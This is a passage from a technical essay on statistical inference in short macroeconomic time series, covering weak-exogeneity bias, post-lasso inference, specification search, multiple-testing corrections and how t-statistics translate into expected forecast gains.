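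Mikusheva and Sølvsten (2024), in *Linear Regression with Weak Exogeneity*, calculate how large the resulting bias can be. They assume weak exogeneity, the usual assumption in time series, which means that an error is unrelated to current and past regressors but may affect future ones. Even if this feedback lasts only one quarter and no regressor is close to a random walk, the bias is roughly proportional to ρK/T, where K is the number of regressors and ρ is now their average autocorrelation. If K grows in proportion to T, the least squares estimates converge to the wrong value as the sample grows.

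To find realistic magnitudes for the bias, they took 108 US macroeconomic series over 200 quarters, removed the trends and drew regressions at random. They then simulated data with the feedback estimated in each regression. The bias is concentrated in the combination of coefficients that matches how the regressors respond to an error. In that combination, the bias was about half a standard deviation of the estimate with 25 regressors and about one standard deviation with 50. If the estimate is normally distributed, a nominal 5% test of that combination would reject a true null about 8% of the time with 25 regressors and 17% with 50.

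Most individual coefficients are less affected. Mikusheva and Sølvsten compared least squares with their corrected estimator on the actual data. The two differed significantly for 21% of coefficients in regressions with five regressors and 6% in regressions with 100. The share falls because a larger regression spreads the bias over more coefficients, but the number affected in each regression still rises from about one to about six.

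They also offer a warning sign that needs only the regressors. Let M be the matrix that turns any series into its residuals from a regression on all of them. The sum of the entries just below M's diagonal, divided by the number of observations T, has a size of about ρK/T, where K is the number of regressors and ρ is their average autocorrelation. Researchers should worry when it exceeds 5–10%. With 60 observations, a constant and four regressors with an average autocorrelation of 0.7 give roughly (1 + 4 × 0.7)/60, or 6%, so a sample as short as the one in the invented table is already within that range.

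### Inference after the lasso

A forecaster with more candidate regressors than observations cannot use least squares. A common alternative, the lasso, adds a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. The penalty also shrinks the remaining coefficients towards zero, so their ordinary t-statistics are invalid. For data without strong persistence, statisticians correct this with the desparsified lasso, which regresses the regressor of interest on all the others using a second lasso and uses the residuals to undo the shrinkage.

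*LASSO Inference for High Dimensional Predictive Regressions* (Gao, Lee and colleagues, 2024) explains why this correction fails with persistent regressors. If the regressors are random walks, the second lasso is a spurious regression, so its residuals stay highly persistent and the Stambaugh bias remains. In a simulation with 300 observations, 150 persistent regressors and 300 stationary ones, the t-statistics for a coefficient whose true value was zero were centred far from zero.

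Their remedy replaces the variable of interest with a weighted sum of its past changes, with less weight on older ones. This filtered series is less persistent, and in the same simulation the t-statistics came close to a standard normal distribution. The theory does not cover cointegrated regressors, which limits its use with macroeconomic variables in levels.

Newer methods may not allow for feedback from the errors to later values of the regressors. In *Inference in High-Dimensional Time Series Regression Models*, Lahiry and Tieplova (2026) derive valid intervals for ridge regression with many autocorrelated regressors, but they assume that the errors are independent of the regressors at all dates, a condition that few macroeconomic regressions satisfy.

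### One national series repeated across cities

Economists sometimes try to escape a short sample by pooling regions. This adds little information about a national variable, because its value on a given date is the same everywhere. Karthikeyan, Bid and Pan (2026), in *FACTS-MAS*, ran into this problem when they tested whether national economic series help to explain changes in the number of homes for sale in 15 US metropolitan areas. Their panel had 5,850 weekly observations, and the p-values depended heavily on the standard errors:

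| National variable | Clustered by metropolitan area | Wild cluster bootstrap | Driscoll–Kraay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage rate | 0.575 | 0.611 | 0.973 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.042 | 0.073 | 0.712 |
| Consumer prices | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.463 |
| Unemployment | 0.548 | 0.577 | 0.264 |

Clustered standard errors allow for correlation over time within an area but treat the areas as independent of each other. The wild cluster bootstrap keeps that assumption and adjusts for having only 15 areas. Driscoll–Kraay errors first combine all the areas at each date and then apply a HAC correction to the single series that results. Only this last method allows for a shock that hits every housing market in the same week. (The adjustment for having tested four variables is a separate matter.)

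If every area has data for every week and its own constant, the pooled slope on a national variable equals the slope from regressing the average across areas on that variable. The 5,850 rows from 15 areas therefore amount to 390 weekly observations. If the errors of any two areas have a correlation of r, a formula that treats all the rows as independent understates the variance by a factor of 1 + 14r. With r = 0.5, the factor is 8, so the standard error should be 2.8 times as large. Adding more areas would average out local noise but would not add any weeks.

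Even 390 is too high, because the federal funds series is monthly and has only about 90 values in that period. Karthikeyan and colleagues count one substantial episode of rising rates and three of falling rates in their sample.

The jump from 0.042 to 0.712 probably overstates the effect of the standard errors alone. The first two columns come from a regression with a separate constant for each quarter of each year, and the last column comes from one without these constants, so the estimates also use different variation in the federal funds rate. Still, the forecasts give no reason to trust the 0.042. A model based on the four national variables had an average error of 4.26% four weeks ahead, slightly worse than the 4.19% from assuming no change in the number of homes.

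### Repairs and what they cost

For HAC standard errors, the easiest correction is to use a different critical value. Fixed-smoothing critical values treat the number of lags as a fixed share of the sample, which accounts for both the downward bias and the variability of the standard error. For Newey–West errors in 60 quarters of data, the 5% cutoff rises from 1.96 to about 2.3 with six lags and 2.7 with 14, so a t-statistic of 2.1 is no longer significant. An effect that the 1.96 cutoff would detect 80% of the time is detected roughly 70% of the time with a cutoff of 2.3. Some of this loss of power is only apparent, because the 1.96 cutoff also produces too many false positives.

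A bootstrap instead estimates the critical value by simulation. Clark and McCracken held the regressors fixed and generated artificial outcomes in which the predictors had no effect but the errors had the same autocorrelation as the residuals. They then recalculated the test on each artificial sample. This brought the rejection rates at 12 months down to between 8.6% and 11.1%, close to the intended 10%. In actual data on 12-month stock returns, it cut the number of significant predictors from seven out of 16 to three. (They also propose a stricter test, of whether a predictor is strong enough to improve forecasts.)

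Their simulations had little Stambaugh bias because surprises in returns and surprises in the equity-issuance predictor were correlated at only about 0.1. A bootstrap that holds the regressors fixed cannot reproduce that bias, because its regressors cannot react to the outcome.

Persistent regressors need a method that deals with the persistence itself. The most widely used is IVX, and Gao and colleagues built its filter into their lasso correction. Filtering removes some of the regressor's slow movement, which contains much of the information. For a random-walk regressor, quadrupling the sample divides the least squares standard error by 4, but the filtered lasso standard error by only about 2.8. In regressions with few regressors, researchers usually choose a milder filter, with which quadrupling the sample divides the standard error by about 3.9.

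IVX can still reject too often when volatility shifts for long periods, as it did in many countries between the 1970s and the 1990s. Ibragimov and colleagues designed their tests for that situation and use only the sign of the regressor, which also makes the tests robust to extreme values. The tests lose a lot of power in ordinary use, because most regressions need a constant, and to remove it the method takes differences and keeps only every second observation. The loss grows with the persistence of the regressor, so it is largest where ordinary t-tests are least reliable.

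The correction for many regressors sacrifices much less precision. Mikusheva and Sølvsten combine each quarter's regressors with the next quarter's, in a proportion that makes the two sources of bias cancel. In their simulations, this removed the bias with almost no increase in the standard deviation of the estimates. The method is designed for feedback that lasts one quarter. Longer feedback needs a more complicated version that they have not fully worked out. A forecaster who suspects that the feedback lasts longer can reduce the bias by using fewer regressors, at the risk of leaving out one that matters.

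## Allowing for the search behind the reported regressors

The corrections for short time series take the list of regressors as given. But published regressions often result from a specification search, in which the researcher tries several regressors, lags or samples and reports the version that looks best. The reported p-value is then too small, even if the standard error is correct.

A p-value is calculated as if the researcher would test the same regressor in every sample. A researcher who reports whichever regressor has the largest t-statistic might report a different one in each sample, and the largest of many t-statistics is usually large. Leeb and Pötscher (2006) make the more general point that the usual theory assumes a model given in advance, and that estimates from a model chosen with the same data may behave quite differently.

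### How quickly false positives accumulate

Suppose an economist tests 20 independent candidates one at a time, and none has any effect. The chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The best of the 20 has a t-statistic above 2.1 in absolute value in about half of all samples, so the credit spread's t-statistic of −2.10 in the invented table would be an ordinary result for the best of 20 useless predictors.

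Reporting a confidence interval does not correct for this search. In *P values and the search for significance*, Altman and Krzywinski (2017) simulated choosing the most significant of ten results when there was no true effect. The 95% interval for the chosen result excluded zero about 40% of the time.

Correlation among the candidates makes a false positive less likely, but false positives then arrive in groups:

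| Correlation between any two candidates | Chance that at least one of 20 is significant | Average number significant when any are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 16% | 6.4 |

The average number of false positives is one in every row, since 5% of 20 is one. Six confidence surveys that all predict growth provide hardly more evidence than one survey if their correlation is 0.9. Altman and Krzywinski warn that such a group can also suggest a plausible but wrong explanation.

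Choosing the lag also raises the chance that a useless candidate appears significant. Picking the best of four independent lags would raise it from 5% to 19%. If the candidate has an autocorrelation of 0.9, neighbouring lags are nearly the same variable, so the chance rises only to about 10%. Choosing among five start dates, which leave the latest 12, 24, 36, 48 or 60 quarters, raises it from 5% to about 14%. With 20 independent useless candidates and a 10% chance for each, at least one is significant in 88% of samples.

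### Freedman's screening experiment

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed how convincing a regression on pure noise can look. He generated 100 observations of an outcome and 50 regressors, all unrelated, and ran a regression with all 50. He then kept the regressors with p-values below 0.25 and ran a second regression on the same data. Freedman did this ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, repeated it 1,000 times, with these averages:

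| | All 50 regressors | Regressors with p < 0.25 only |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F-statistic for all coefficients | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value of the F-test | 0.50 | 0.011 |

The first regression has a high R², but its F-test gives the right answer. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains the high R² by showing that, with useless regressors, R² averages roughly the number of regressors divided by the number of observations. Twenty useless regressors in 60 quarters would give an R² of about 0.34 on average, higher than the 0.31 in the invented table.

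The second regression is the misleading one, because its F-test does not account for the selection of its regressors. When regressors are uncorrelated, the F-statistic is roughly the average of their squared t-statistics, which is about 1 if they are useless. Usually 12 or 13 of the 50 regressors pass the screen of a p-value below 0.25. Passing requires a t-statistic above 1.15 in absolute value, and the squares of such t-statistics average 2.9 even when the regressors are useless.

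Fifty regressors for 100 observations is an extreme case, but a smaller search can also select useless variables. Altman and Krzywinski applied forward selection, which adds the most significant variable at each step, to ten useless predictors and 100 observations. It selected at least one predictor in 82.8% of samples. A 5% entry rule would have done so in only about 40%, so they must have used a looser one. A p-value cutoff near 0.16, which is equivalent to the popular Akaike information criterion for a single variable, would give about 82%.

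### Intervals after dropping insignificant regressors

Many researchers drop the insignificant variables from a regression and re-estimate it. This keeps the regressors that happened to fit the noise, so the estimated error variance is too small. In Alexej's simulations the true error variance was 1, but an R² of 0.31 with about 12 regressors implies an estimate of 0.79. The standard errors are then about 11% too small. *Honest confidence intervals for the error variance in stepwise regression* uses the Bonferroni inequality to correct the interval for the error variance, and finds the correction most important when there are many candidate regressors.

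The other consequence is usually worse because the remaining coefficients absorb part of the dropped variables' effects, which centres their intervals in the wrong place. In the earlier example of two business surveys, a forecaster who drops the second whenever it is insignificant at the 5% level does so in about five samples out of six. In those samples, the first survey's 95% interval contains its true coefficient of 0.5 only 15% of the time. Across all samples, including those where both surveys stay in the equation, the interval contains the true value about 26% of the time.

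A consistent selection rule, one that finds the right model with near certainty as the sample grows, does not remove this problem, though some economists hope it will. Leeb and Pötscher (2005), in *Model Selection and Inference*, call it a myth that such a rule makes the selection step harmless in large samples. The guarantee applies to a coefficient of fixed size, but at every sample size some coefficients are on the borderline between being kept and dropped. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard consistent rule, keeps a variable if its t-statistic exceeds roughly the square root of ln T, where T is the number of observations. It drops a variable with a true t-ratio of 2 about 51% of the time with 60 observations, 63% with 240 and 85% with 10,000. Dropping a variable that is correlated with the others shifts their confidence intervals.

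When regressors are correlated, the search may also select a variable that fits well only because it is correlated with the one that matters. Suppose growth depends only on the second survey, with a coefficient of 0.5. The first survey still fits growth better in about 31% of samples, and its t-statistic in those samples is typically around 3. A reader who then takes the table as evidence that growth depends on the first survey would be wrong.

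### How selection exaggerates a coefficient

Suppose a researcher tests a single regressor and reports it only if it is significant. The reported estimates are too large on average, because the researcher has discarded the small ones. The exaggeration depends on the true t-ratio:

| True t-ratio | Chance of significance at 5% | Average size of significant estimates ÷ true size | Share of significant estimates with the wrong sign |
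|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 4.8 | 9% |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 | 1% |
| 2 | 52% | 1.4 | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 85% | 1.1 | under 0.1% |

If a regressor's true t-ratio is 1, its t-statistic is normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The t-statistics that are significant, those beyond 1.96 in absolute value, average 2.5 in absolute value. If the credit spread's true coefficient were −0.40, with a standard error of 0.40, the significant estimates would average about 1.0 in absolute value. Choosing the best of several regressors exaggerates its estimated effect even without a significance threshold. If 20 independent predictors all have a true t-ratio of 1, the largest estimate averages about 2.9 times its true value.

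A significant result is weaker evidence of a real effect in a small, noisy sample than in a large one, although researchers sometimes argue that it is more impressive because it was found despite the noise. Noise makes real effects harder to detect, but a useless predictor is still significant 5% of the time, whatever the sample's length. In the earlier example with 20 real predictors among 100 candidates, a power of 30% gave 6 true findings and 4 false ones. A power of 17% would give 3.4 true findings and still 4 false ones, and the estimates for the true findings would be more exaggerated. With a sample 16 times as long, the credit spread's standard error would be 0.10 and its true t-ratio 4, so its significant estimates would average barely more than the true value of 0.40.

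### Remedies and what they cost

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 candidates, a p-value must be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which means a t-statistic of about 3.0. Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. It gives the same protection against any false positive and never rejects fewer hypotheses, though the gain is often small. If the two smallest p-values are 0.0010 and 0.0026, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, but both are under Holm.

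The main drawback is lower power. An effect that an ordinary 5% test would detect 80% of the time is detected only 41% of the time at the stricter cutoff. The exaggeration also gets worse, because the stricter cutoff excludes more of the moderate estimates. At a true t-ratio of 1, the estimates that pass average about 3.4 times the true value instead of 2.5.

Bonferroni and Holm are also stricter than necessary when the candidates are near-copies. With 20 candidates and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, a cutoff of about 2.5 would be enough. The reality check that the econometrician Halbert White published in 2000 takes this correlation into account. It works as follows:

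1. Record how much each candidate model improves on the benchmark in each period, and find the best average improvement.
2. Resample blocks of dates many times, keeping all the candidates together, after subtracting each one's average improvement so that none has a real advantage.
3. Find the best average improvement in each artificial sample. The p-value is the share of these that are at least as large as the actual one.

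The reality check requires results for every model tried, including the abandoned ones, so a reader with only the published table cannot run it. Adding very poor models to the list makes a good one harder to detect. Economists mostly use the test to compare forecasts, since searching over out-of-sample results is just as misleading as searching over in-sample ones.

Researchers sometimes report individual coefficients only if the F-test for the whole regression is significant. If the regression has a single regressor and it is useless, every result reported under this rule is a false positive. McGough, Witten and Kessler (2025), in *Valid F-screening in linear regression*, derive p-values that correct for this selection and can be calculated from the published table alone. In the simplest case, the corrected p-value is the ordinary p-value divided by the probability that the regression would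 pass the F-test if the regressor were useless, given how well the other regressors fit.

In the invented table, the correction changes nothing. The equation needs an R² of about 0.156 to pass at the 5% level, and the other three regressors reach 0.255 without the credit spread. Suppose instead that the full R² were 0.17 and the credit spread's t-statistic still −2.10. The others would then reach only 0.103, and the equation would pass only if the credit spread's t-statistic exceeded about 1.85 in absolute value. The corrected p-value is 0.040/0.070, or about 0.58. (The method assumes independent, normally distributed errors, and it does not adjust for testing several coefficients.)

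Statisticians have developed post-selection intervals for other selection rules too. They are wider than ordinary intervals, and many of them cover a different quantity. If the forecaster drops the second survey, such an interval is usually meant to contain the first survey's coefficient when it is alone in the equation, which is 0.975, rather than its coefficient when both surveys are included, which is 0.5.

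It is simpler to choose the regressors on one part of the data and test them on another. Altman and Krzywinski consider an independent test sample the only universally acceptable way to validate a model after selection. But if a test on all 60 quarters has an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a test on half of them has only about a 51% chance. McGough and colleagues find that their correction compares favourably with splitting in how much information it keeps about the coefficients.

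Pre-specification, which means writing down the regression before seeing the data, does not reduce statistical power, but it is hard to do credibly in macroeconomics because anyone who writes a plan today already knows about the inflation of the 1970s and the recession of 2008. Dyer describes a sequence that works better in medicine, in which exploratory studies propose predictors and separate studies then try to confirm them using an analysis based on existing knowledge. A macroeconomist who wants 60 new quarters of data to confirm a predictor has to wait fifteen years.

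### Estimating a search that nobody reported

Under the Bonferroni rule, a result with p-value p remains significant at the 5% level if the search covered no more than about 0.05/p candidate regressors. The limit is one candidate for a p-value of 0.04, five for 0.01 and 50 for 0.001.

The next step is to guess how many candidates the researcher could have tried, since even a rough guess is better than assuming there was only one. The rows of the table give a minimum. In experimental economics, Young's *Channelling Fisher* found that regressions with several treatment measures and at least one coefficient significant at the 1% level had 5.9 treatment measures on average, of which 1.7 were significant. Robustness tables and earlier drafts often reveal more candidates. A third lag without the first two, or a sample that starts in an odd quarter for no stated reason, suggests a search over lags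 or dates. Near-copies should together count as little more than one candidate. If the credit spread was the best of ten different indicators at two well-separated lags, the chance that at least one of 20 useless candidates would do as well is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56%.

A search can also be spread across many researchers, none of whom does anything wrong. If 20 economists each test one predictor on the same postwar GDP data, and only the one with a significant result publishes, that paper's p-value needs the same adjustment as if one person had run all 20 tests. The adjustment then depends on how many predictors the profession has tried, which nobody knows.

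Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin (2002), in *Spurious Regressions in Financial Economics?*, studied this problem for predictors of US stock returns. They drew 500 series at random from 10,866 economic series and used their properties to simulate a search among useless predictors. With 66 months of data and unpredictable returns, the 5% cutoff for the t-statistic was 2.3 for one candidate and 5.2 for the best of 250. A normal distribution would give about 3.7 for the best of 250. The simulated cutoff is probably higher because Newey–West standard errors are noisy in so short a sample.

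The search was more misleading when expected returns were persistent, because persistent candidates were then more likely to look significant and so be chosen. If persistent expected returns accounted for 15% of the variance of returns, the cutoff for the best of 250 candidates rose to 6.3. Under similar assumptions, a search over only ten candidates could explain all the published regressions reviewed, which came from nine major studies.

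Ferson and colleagues also note that the published predictors look as if they came from such a search. The median autocorrelation of these predictors was 0.95, against 0.02 for the 500 random series (after differencing those that appeared to be random walks). This evidence is suggestive at best, because good predictors would also be persistent if true expected returns are. The result of Ferson and colleagues also gives more reason to doubt the particular predictors than to doubt that returns are predictable, because persistence adds the extra bias only if expected returns vary. A reader of a growth regression faces the same difficulty with the credit spread, which is persistent and has been tested by many economists on largely the same recessions.

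## Converting a t-statistic into an expected forecast gain

If a t-statistic has passed the earlier checks, so that its standard error is right and nobody chose the regressor by trying several candidates, a short formula converts it into an expected change in forecast accuracy. For the credit spread in the invented table, the formula gives an expected improvement of about 4%, with a very wide margin of error.

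### The cost of omission and the cost of estimation

In a regression with a constant and one regressor, x, measured from its mean, growth in the next quarter is the constant plus βx plus an error with variance σ². A forecaster who leaves x out omits βx from every forecast, which adds β²·Var(x) to the MSFE.

A forecaster who includes x has to use an estimate of β. The estimate has a sampling variance of σ²/(T·Var(x)), and the forecast multiplies the sampling error by x. On average this adds

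[σ²/(T·Var(x))] · Var(x) = σ²/T

Estimating a regressor's coefficient adds the same amount to the expected squared forecast error whatever the variance of x. When x varies more, its coefficient is estimated more precisely, but the remaining error is multiplied by larger values of x, and the two effects cancel. With 60 quarters of data, the added amount is 1/60, or 1.7%, of the error variance.

The omission cost depends on the square of the true t-ratio, which statisticians call the noncentrality parameter and which is written λ here. Since λ = T·Var(x)·β²/σ², the omission cost β²·Var(x) equals σ²λ/T. Subtracting the estimation cost gives

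reduction in MSFE from including x = σ²(λ − 1)/T

Including x helps only if λ is greater than 1, that is, if the population coefficient is larger in magnitude than its standard error. For the credit spread, with a standard error of 0.40, the true value would have to be below −0.40 or above 0.40. The 95% interval runs from −1.64 to −0.04, so it excludes zero but includes values between −0.40 and −0.04, which are too small to be worth estimating.

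The formula doesn't change when the equation has other regressors, because the standard error, and therefore λ, already accounts for their correlation with x. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, study the case of two correlated regressors and find the same break-even point at every correlation short of 1. In a sample of 50, the exact break-even point is a true t-ratio of 0.98.

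When k regressors are added at once, estimating their coefficients adds σ²k/T to the expected squared forecast error, and λ measures the regressors' joint strength. They improve forecasts on average if λ exceeds k.

The idea dates back to at least 1968, when Toro-Vizcarrondo and Wallace published a test based on mean squared error. In *Weaker Criteria and Tests for Linear Restrictions in Regression* (1972), Wallace objected that the standard F-test doesn't account for the trade-off between bias and variance. Trenkler and Toutenburg applied the argument to forecasts in 1992, but assumed normal, independent errors with constant variance and regressors that never respond to past outcomes. Clark and McCracken dropped most of those assumptions, but their result holds only approximately in finite samples.

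### Estimating the gain

Nobody knows λ, but the t-statistic contains information about it. A t-statistic is the true t-ratio plus noise with a variance of about 1, so t² is on average about λ + 1. Putting t² − 1 in place of λ gives

estimated reduction in MSFE = σ²(t² − 2)/T

With t = 2.1 and T = 60, the expected forecast gain is (4.41 − 2)/60, or 4.0% of the error variance. In the invented regression, a gain of this size would lower the typical forecast error from about 2.23 to 2.19 percentage points of growth.

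The estimate is also very imprecise. A 95% interval for the true t-ratio is 2.1 ± 1.96, or 0.14 to 4.06. The corresponding λ lies between 0.02 and 16.5, and the gain between roughly −2% and +26%. A t-statistic just large enough to reject zero is therefore compatible with anything from a slight loss of accuracy to a large improvement.

For k regressors the estimated reduction is σ²k(F − 2)/T, where F is the joint F-statistic. Applied to the invented table, the two formulas give:

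| Left out of the equation | Test statistic | Estimated rise in MSFE, % of error variance |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth this quarter | t = 1.38 | −0.2 |
| Term spread | t = 0.85 | −2.1 |
| Credit spread | t = −2.10 | 4.0 |
| Consumer sentiment | t = 0.70 | −2.5 |
| Credit spread and sentiment | F = 5.2 | 11 |
| All four | F = 6.2 | 28 |

Two of the negative figures, −2.1 and −2.5, are too low to be right, because leaving out a completely useless regressor saves only 1.7% of the error variance. The formula produces such values whenever t is below 1 in absolute value, because the implied λ is then negative. A sensible reading is that these regressors are probably close to useless, given the others.

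The effects in the rows can't be added together either. Leaving out the credit spread worsens the forecast by an estimated 4.0% and leaving out sentiment improves it slightly, but leaving out both worsens it by 11%. When only one is left out, the other partly substitutes for it.

### Dropping one or both of two correlated regressors

This is easier to see in the earlier example of two business surveys with a correlation of 0.95, where the true values are known. Each survey has a true t-ratio of about 1, so λ is 0.975, almost exactly the break-even value. With 40 quarters and an error variance of 1, the costs are:

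| Surveys in the equation | Cost of omission | Cost of estimation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| One | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| Neither | 0.975 | 0 | 0.975 |

Dropping either survey alone makes practically no difference to the forecasts, but dropping both nearly doubles the MSFE. Since neither survey is significant in most samples, a forecaster who deletes every insignificant variable at once will often drop both. Deleting one variable at a time and re-estimating the equation after each step avoids this, because the remaining survey is then clearly significant.

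If the gap between the two surveys is unusually wide when the forecaster makes the forecast, the omission error and the estimation error both grow in proportion to the gap. The choice between using one survey and using both then matters more for accuracy, but the break-even point is still λ = 1. Castle and colleagues find the same break-even point when they shift the mean of a regressor by four standard deviations just after the sample ends, provided the forecaster knows the regressor's new value and its coefficient has not changed.

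### Cut-offs for the t-statistic

The estimated gain is positive when t² is greater than 2, or equivalently when |t| is greater than 1.41. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) has nearly the same cut-off. AIC is T times the log of the average squared residual, plus 2 for every coefficient, and the forecaster picks the model with the lowest value. Adding a regressor lowers the first term by about t² and raises the second by 2. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds ln T per coefficient instead of 2, so its cut-off for |t| is √ln T.

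Establishing that the regressor improves forecasts requires rejecting λ = 1, the point of equal accuracy, instead of λ = 0. This stricter test takes a t-statistic of about 2.65 at the 5% level. The last three columns show how often a regressor passes each cut-off if it is useless (λ = 0), at break-even (λ = 1) or strong (λ = 9).

| Cut-off for the absolute t-statistic | Meaning | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 9 |
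|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | Estimated forecast gain is positive (AIC) | 16% | 35% | 94% |
| 1.96 | Coefficient differs from zero at the 5% level | 5% | 17% | 85% |
| 2.02 | BIC with 60 observations | 4% | 15% | 84% |
| 2.65 | Forecast gain established at the 5% level | 1% | 5% | 64% |

With 60 quarters of data, BIC's cut-off for the t-statistic happens to be close to that of the usual 5% test. With 240 observations it rises to 2.34, although the break-even λ is still 1. The higher cut-off suits someone who wants to identify the regressors with nonzero coefficients better than it suits a forecaster.

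The cut-off that gives the best forecasts depends on λ. In *Minimax Regret Significance Points*, Sawa and Hiromatsu (1973) chose the cut-off with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the extra error compared with a forecaster who knew whether to keep the regressor. They found a value between 1.37 and 1.38 in all but very small samples, and warned that the 5% and 10% levels could perform extremely badly for some true values. But with 60 quarters and a single doubtful regressor, the largest regret is only about 1.0% of the error variance with a cut-off of 1.37 and 2.4% with 1.96. Castle and colleagues report effects of a similar size. In samples of 50, selecting at the 5% level instead of always keeping the regressor lowers the MSFE by up to 1.8% if the regressor is useless and raises it by up to 3% if it is moderately strong. They recommend a significance level of about 16%, which is again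 the AIC cut-off.

These small losses in accuracy add up across regressors, so a loose cut-off can be the worse choice when there are many candidates. Suppose a forecaster screens 20 uncorrelated candidates that are all useless, using a sample of 60 quarters. With a cut-off of 1.41, about three survive and raise the MSFE by an average of 19% of the error variance. With 1.96, only one survives and the rise is 9%. Castle and colleagues accept that the right significance level depends on how many of the candidates are likely to matter. *The optimal size of a preliminary test of linear restrictions* adds that the minimax result no longer holds if the equation omits other relevant regressors, as nearly every macroeconomic equation must. A cut-off of 1.41 is a reasonable default for a handful of regressors that theory suggests, but not for a long list.

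### Significant regressors that hurt and insignificant ones that help

A regressor with a true t-ratio of 1.5 has a λ of 2.25, so including it lowers the MSFE by 1.25/60, or about 2% of the error variance. Yet it is significant at the 5% level in only about a third of samples. In the other two-thirds, a forecaster who selects by p-value drops a useful predictor. Dyer raises the same objection to stepwise selection in medical research, where small data sets lead researchers to exclude variables for lack of statistical power.

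The opposite mistake arises because significant estimates tend to be exaggerated. A regressor with a true t-ratio of 1 is exactly at break-even, so including it neither raises nor lowers the MSFE on average over all samples. In the samples where it is significant, however, estimation error adds an average of 2.5σ²/T to the MSFE, instead of the usual σ²/T, while leaving the regressor out would still add only σ²/T. Including it in those samples therefore raises the MSFE by an average of 1.5σ²/T, which is about 2.5% of the error variance with 60 quarters of data.

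The forecaster would see nothing wrong, because in the same samples the formula (t² − 2)/T gives an average estimated gain of about 7%. The formula is right on average over all samples, but it greatly overstates the average gain in those where the regressor is significant. If the forecaster includes a regressor only when it is significant at the 5% level, its true t-ratio has to exceed about 1.33, rather than 1, for including it to help.

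Lo and colleagues make a broader version of this argument in *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors* (2015). Geneticists had found many variants with a statistically significant link to disease, but these were disappointing predictors of who would fall ill. Lo and colleagues argue that significance and predictive power depend on different properties of the underlying distributions, and that highly predictive variables can also fail to look significant. On a much-studied breast cancer data set, their selection method, which wasn't designed around significance, cut the classification error rate from 30% to 8%. Genetic studies have far more candidate variables than a growth regression and often far more observations, so the size of that improvement is a poor guide to what to expect in macroeconomics.

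### Clark and McCracken's test

Clark and McCracken's test uses the ordinary in-sample statistic with a higher critical value. Under the usual null hypothesis, the squared t-statistic follows a chi-squared distribution, and the 10% critical value is 2.706. Under equal forecast accuracy, it follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution with noncentrality parameter λ = 1, and the critical value is 5.217. The cut-off for |t| therefore rises from 1.645 to 2.28. For k regressors, λ = k.

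The p-value rises from 0.04 to about 0.14 for the credit spread, and from 0.009 to about 0.07 for the credit spread and sentiment together. So there is fairly good evidence that the pair improves forecasts, but only weak evidence that the credit spread does so once sentiment is in the equation.

Clark and McCracken also ran their stock-return simulations with coefficients just large enough for the larger model and the benchmark to forecast equally well. For one-month returns, ordinary tests at the 10% level rejected the hypothesis of zero coefficients in 23% to 38% of samples. These rejections were correct because the coefficients were not zero, but it would have been wrong to take them as evidence of better forecasts. Clark and McCracken's new bootstrap critical values lowered the rejection rate to between 7.9% and 9.0%.

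The differences in accuracy were tiny. With 240 months and an error variance of 18, adding a useless predictor raised the average squared forecast error by 0.094, and adding a predictor with a coefficient of 0.3 lowered it by 0.086. Both changes are about half a per cent of the error variance, and measuring them took 20,000 simulated samples.

They then tested 16 predictors of US stock returns with monthly data from 1956 to 2002. At the one-month horizon, seven were significant at the 10% level by ordinary one-sided tests, including net equity issuance, the return on long-term bonds and the term spread. None was significant by the new test. Net equity issuance had the largest t-statistic, 2.14, and its p-value rose from about 0.02 to 0.13 under the new test.

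With 564 months of data, the formula (t² − 2)/T gives an estimated gain from equity issuance of (4.58 − 2)/564, or just under 0.5% of the variance of returns. Two of the seven predictors, the dividend–price ratio and the dividend yield, have t-statistics below 1.41, so their estimated gains are slightly negative even though they are significant in a one-sided test.

For 12-month returns, only the bond return passed, with a t-statistic of 4.0 and a bootstrap p-value of 0.002. Multiplying the p-value by 16 to allow for the number of predictors still gives only 0.03, so this is the most credible result in the exercise.

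The test also has a serious drawback, which is low power. When Clark and McCracken gave one predictor a coefficient large enough to improve one-month forecasts, their one-sided test detected the improvement in 13% of samples of 240 months and 37% of samples of 600. The ordinary test rejected in 44% and 73% of those samples. A regressor that fails the one-sided test may well be useful, and a forecaster who requires a pass will use the benchmark most of the time. The test is therefore better suited to judging a published claim that a variable improves forecasts than to choosing a model. Clark and McCracken also point out that when the two models are equally accurate, the average of their forecasts is better than either, so a forecaster can combine the models instead of choosing one.

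### Whether forecasters need significance tests at all

Some forecasters would go further and abandon significance tests. Armstrong (2007) argued in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting* that researchers should never use them to report findings about forecasting, even when they do the tests correctly. He considered effect sizes, confidence intervals, replications and meta-analyses better for this purpose.

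Armstrong's main example is the M3-Competition, which compared forecasting methods on a large collection of series. Its organisers concluded that a combination of three methods was more accurate than the individual methods, with an error 4.7% smaller than that of the typical component. In 2005 Koning, Franses, Hibon and Stekler ran significance tests on the results and wrote that the combination had not been proven superior. Armstrong replied that they had tested the combination against the best of the three methods, which a forecaster can rarely identify in advance. In 30 earlier comparisons, the combination was more accurate than the typical component every time, by 12.5% on average. Armstrong is persuasive on this example, mainly because the tests used a different comparison and left out the earlier evidence.

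The journal published three comments, by Goodwin (*Should we be using significance tests in forecasting research?*, 2007), Ord (*Comments on "Significance tests harm progress in forecasting"*, 2007) and Stekler. Armstrong's rejoinder, *Statistical Significance Tests are Unnecessary Even When Properly Done and Properly Interpreted* (2007), reports that all three agreed that researchers often misuse the tests and that readers misinterpret even good ones. Two still rejected the claim that properly used tests are unnecessary.

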